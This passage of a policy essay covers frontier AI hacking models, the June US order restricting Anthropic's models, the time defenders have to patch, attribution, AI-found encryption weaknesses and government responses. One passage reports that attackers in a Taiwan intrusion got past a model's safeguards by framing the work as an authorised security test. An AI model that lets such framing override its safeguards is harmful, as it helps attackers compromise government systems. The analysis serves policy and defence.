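Businesses and governments in allied countries lost both models without warning, and usually had no right to compensation. Companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the US government published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

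They compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to worry other countries. Russia restored its own system, GLONASS, and Europe and China each built a new one, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Allies could likewise pay for their own models, though few could afford to keep up with the frontier.

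In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a misguided response to one. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers also lost access to the models. But a European ministry that relies on an American model would lose access under such an order, whatever the motive.

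CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the ban pushed European and Asian customers towards other suppliers, including Chinese developers of open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, but China could stop publishing new ones, and its draft export rules from October would restrict some AI tools that find flaws. An ally that switched would also be defending itself with a model some months behind the best American ones at hacking.

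### Months in which to repair

On 22 June, while both models were still off, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and they warn that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

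The agencies gave no evidence or date, but Cheng and colleagues had made a more exact forecast in May. They expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months, or November at the earliest. In August, GLM-5.3 nearly reached that level for browser exploits but not for long operations, so the forecast was too slow for browser exploits and may still be right for other skills. Attacks have changed more slowly than test scores. As of September, Anthropic had not found anyone using its Mythos-class models for malicious hacking.

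A lead helps defenders only if they use it to repair their systems. Someone has to find each flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. In April, makers had fixed almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. If a rival gets an equally good model four months later, the rival can find many of the same flaws and use them against anyone who has not installed the fixes.

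Four months is plenty of time to patch a web browser that updates itself, but very little for an industrial controller that a plant can replace or restart only during planned maintenance. The Five Eyes agencies say delay is most dangerous for such systems.

Defenders also need access to the stronger model during the lead. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who complained that the June order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Approved American organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of a four-month lead. The loss was probably smaller than that, because Mythos 5 was only three days old and partners who had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. The loss would have been much larger if the order had lasted until autumn.

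As long as Chinese developers stay the same distance behind, each new American model gives defenders a head start of another few months. Each model also finds new flaws, which the same people have to repair while they are still fixing the earlier ones.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI has made attacks cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre showing that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. By early 2026, a full attempt cost about £65.

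Defenders have made gains too. In a two-year contest that the US Department of Defense's research agency ran until August 2025, AI systems found and patched flaws in real open-source programs without human help. In July 2025 a Google agent called Big Sleep identified a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM's annual study of breaches found that organisations which made extensive use of AI and automation in their security saved more than $2 million per breach on average, though part of that saving may be because they were already better run and better funded.

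Rebecca Slayton, a scholar whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite, thinks that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what it costs each side to build and run a capable organisation, and that these costs differ from one organisation to another. She considers it too simple to assume, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders must guard everything.

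Repair is where they differ most. If the same share $s$ of the remaining exposed machines gets a fix each week, the share still exposed after $n$ weeks is

$$(1-s)^n$$

The first week after October's PHP flaw gives two real rates, about 25 per cent for American organisations and 4 per cent for Chinese ones. If both had kept up that pace, the results would look like this:

| Time since the fix | Still exposed at 25% a week | Still exposed at 4% a week |
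|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 75% | 96% |
| 4 weeks | 32% | 85% |
| 17 weeks (about four months) | under 1% | 50% |

The real figures would be worse, because organisations fix the easy machines first and some never fix the rest. But the table shows that a four-month lead could help an organisation a great deal if it repairs quickly, and much less if it repairs slowly.

Automated searching for flaws can at first hurt defenders who are slow to install fixes. Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, and a model can cheaply turn that information into an attack, as GLM-5.3-Flash did with Chrome. When defenders use AI to find and fix more flaws, they publish more of these clues, so anyone who hasn't installed the fixes is in more danger than before.

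Better models can write fixes, but testing and installing them is often slower. A hospital has to check that an update won't break its other software, and a small water company may have nobody whose job is to look for updates. Companies are also adding flaws as people with little training use AI to write software that goes straight into daily use.

AI will probably help well-funded organisations that already repair quickly and hurt neglected ones. This matters for national security because a hostile state can choose its targets. The United States has some of the best-defended companies in the world, but the attacks that began in Minnesota in July reached water systems in about a dozen states.

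### Identifying and punishing attackers

AI is making Chinese hacking harder to detect and punish, as Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models*, an opinion article from September.

When hackers use Claude or ChatGPT, the developer can see what they ask for, ban them and publish a report. Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models, and when a hacker runs an open-weight model privately, no developer sees the requests.

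One of Lee's examples is an intrusion in Taiwan in early July. According to the Israeli security company Dream, attackers combined two open-source agent programs and ran up to eight agents over four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the work as an authorised security test. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit. Dream could not tell which model the attackers used, but knowing might not have helped much in identifying them, since anyone can download the same one.

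Lee also cites TeamT5's finding that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models.

His third example partly weakens his case. In August the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a traffic relay run by a Chinese contractor, whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Investigators caught the contractor, which had targeted NASA and the Senate, through the servers its tools relied on, and AI agents also need machines to send their traffic from. Microsoft recognised Midnight Blizzard by its methods and victims without needing to know which model it used. But the contractor had been operating since 2018, so identifying attackers was slow even before AI.

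Deterrence could weaken even if investigators do as well as before. Suppose a state gains $G$ from an operation, which costs $c$ to run, and that the victim identifies and punishes it with probability $q$, at a cost to the state of $P$. The operation is worth running if

$$G > c + qP$$

In an invented example, a state would gain 10 from a cyberattack that costs 4 to run and carries a 40 per cent chance of a penalty of 20. The expected cost is 12, so the state holds back. If AI cuts the running cost to 1, the expected cost falls to 9 and the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the victim's investigators are as good as before. To deter it again, the victim would have to raise the penalty above 22.5 or identify and punish attackers more than 45 per cent of the time. States don't calculate this neatly, but cheaper attacks need stronger deterrence.

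Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the centre of a global network can either cut rivals off from it or watch what they do there. The June order cut people off, but Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign and GTG-20006 because the hackers were using its model. If American companies excluded every hostile hacker, they would no longer see what the hackers were doing, and many of the hackers would move to the models that Lee worries about.

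Watching how adversaries use American models works only while those models are attractive enough to be worth the risk of exposure. It also means tolerating some misuse until somebody notices it, which is easier to justify for ordinary models than for Mythos-class models.

### Secrets and encryption

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). This wording does not rule out a narrow threat now or a widespread one later.

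Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a moment, but finding the primes from their product could take longer than the age of the universe. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so the US government has published replacement standards, called post-quantum cryptography, based on different mathematics.

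News coverage mixed up two separate discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical papers about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Its unreleased models had found a new way for quantum computers to attack some lattice problems. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, a US official told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose article Hindustan Times republished as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

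OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed this. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which suggests the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods those standards replace. The day after the warning, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common one of those older methods. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed which methods are affected.

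Security specialists disagree about how alarmed to be. Filippo Valsorda, who develops cryptographic software, said the NSA's statement was "not business as usual". Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

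The danger to state secrets begins before anyone breaks the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a secret must stay secret for $s$ years, replacing the old encryption takes $m$ years, and someone learns to break it in $b$ years. Messages sent just before the replacement are exposed if

$$s + m > b$$

If a secret must stay safe for five years and its encryption will be broken in six, a four-year migration is too slow, but a six-month migration is just fast enough. President Trump's June executive order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, and 2035 for government agencies to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic now aim to finish migrating in the first half of 2027. A faster migration can't protect anything that a foreign intelligence service has already copied.

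A lead of a few months helps much less against weaknesses in encryption than against software flaws. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but replacing encryption takes years, partly because some of it is built into equipment that stays in use for decades. If Chinese models reached the same mathematical ability four to seven months after American ones, most organisations would not have finished replacing their encryption. Nobody has measured the lag in cryptographic research, though, and it may be longer.

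The attack methods an AI model discovers would also be easier to steal than the model. A new method might fill a few dozen pages, and a spy who obtained those pages and had enough computing power could use the method without the model. CBS News raises the possibility of such a theft.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials privately fear that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed people familiar with the matter. The officials also reportedly resent that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary purposes.

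The American government has close access to new models. An executive order of 2 June gave the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, a role in designing a voluntary scheme for early access. Compliance Week reports that developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model. The stated purpose is testing, and early access does not show that the NSA's hackers use Mythos in operations. Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon have also been hostile. The government banned federal agencies from using the company's tools, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted of having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Chinese planners would still be unwise to assume that American spies are not using the model.

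China also has practical reasons to worry. Its companies did not take part in Project Glasswing, and its organisations seem to install fixes more slowly than American ones. A strong American hacking model would therefore find more unpatched vulnerabilities in China than an equally strong Chinese model would find in the United States.

Before President Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in late September, Chinese officials were drafting possible responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. Neither would hurt Anthropic much, since it does not operate in China.

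### What governments could do

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outsiders for four risks, including hacking, according to Just Security. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures, which it says the order lacked. Anne Neuberger and others also want compulsory security standards for AI laboratories. Unlike restrictions on customers, better laboratory security makes theft harder without taking models away from defenders. But it would slow research, and a rule for American companies alone would not slow Chinese ones.

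Some critics doubt that export controls can do much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that rivals will get around any single control and recommends several layers, including limits on large-scale computing and on access to running models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition. They disagree with supporters of export controls more about China than about domestic rules.

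Others want defenders to get strong models sooner. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI", and called the June order an own goal. Defenders ask models to find and fix flaws in programs, but an attacker can make the same request and exploit the flaws it finds, so a filter that blocks attackers will often block defenders too. To get around this, Anthropic gives vetted organisations looser filters, which works as long as their accounts stay secure. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April showed how one weak supplier can undo the vetting.

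Restrictions can also make it harder for defenders to anticipate new threats. One researcher told Axios that he used frontier models to learn how AI hacking was developing, and feared that limits on American models would leave defenders less prepared for Chinese ones.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* presents talks between the two governments as a way out of a contest over who controls AI models. Both have reason to talk because each fears the other's models and neither wants criminals to have this technology. But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes expert meetings at which the Chinese side cared mostly about chip restrictions and rules on content. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests small steps, such as extending the two countries' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to threats from AI in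 biology.

Limits on hacking would be harder to check than limits on missiles. If hacking skill comes from general coding skill, as Carlini and colleagues found with Mythos Preview, neither side could ban it without holding back its whole software industry. An agreement not to publish the weights of the strongest hacking models looks more realistic. Each government could see whether the other's companies complied. Moonshot has already removed hacking data from a model before release. Neither country would have to give up its own spying, so the agreement would do little to protect either from the other.

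The Five Eyes agencies and Woodward and Rogoyski put basic security first. The agencies recommend connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported equipment, restricting who can log in and rehearsing for a breach. They admit none of this is new. These measures would have stopped or limited most of the AI-assisted attacks on record, because those attacks relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

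Basic precautions are less useful against a state that has its own zero-days, and they don't fix weaknesses in encryption. Dividing a network into sections can still limit how far such an intruder gets. The larger problem is that security agencies have given this advice for years, but the organisations that most need it often lack both the staff and the money to follow it.
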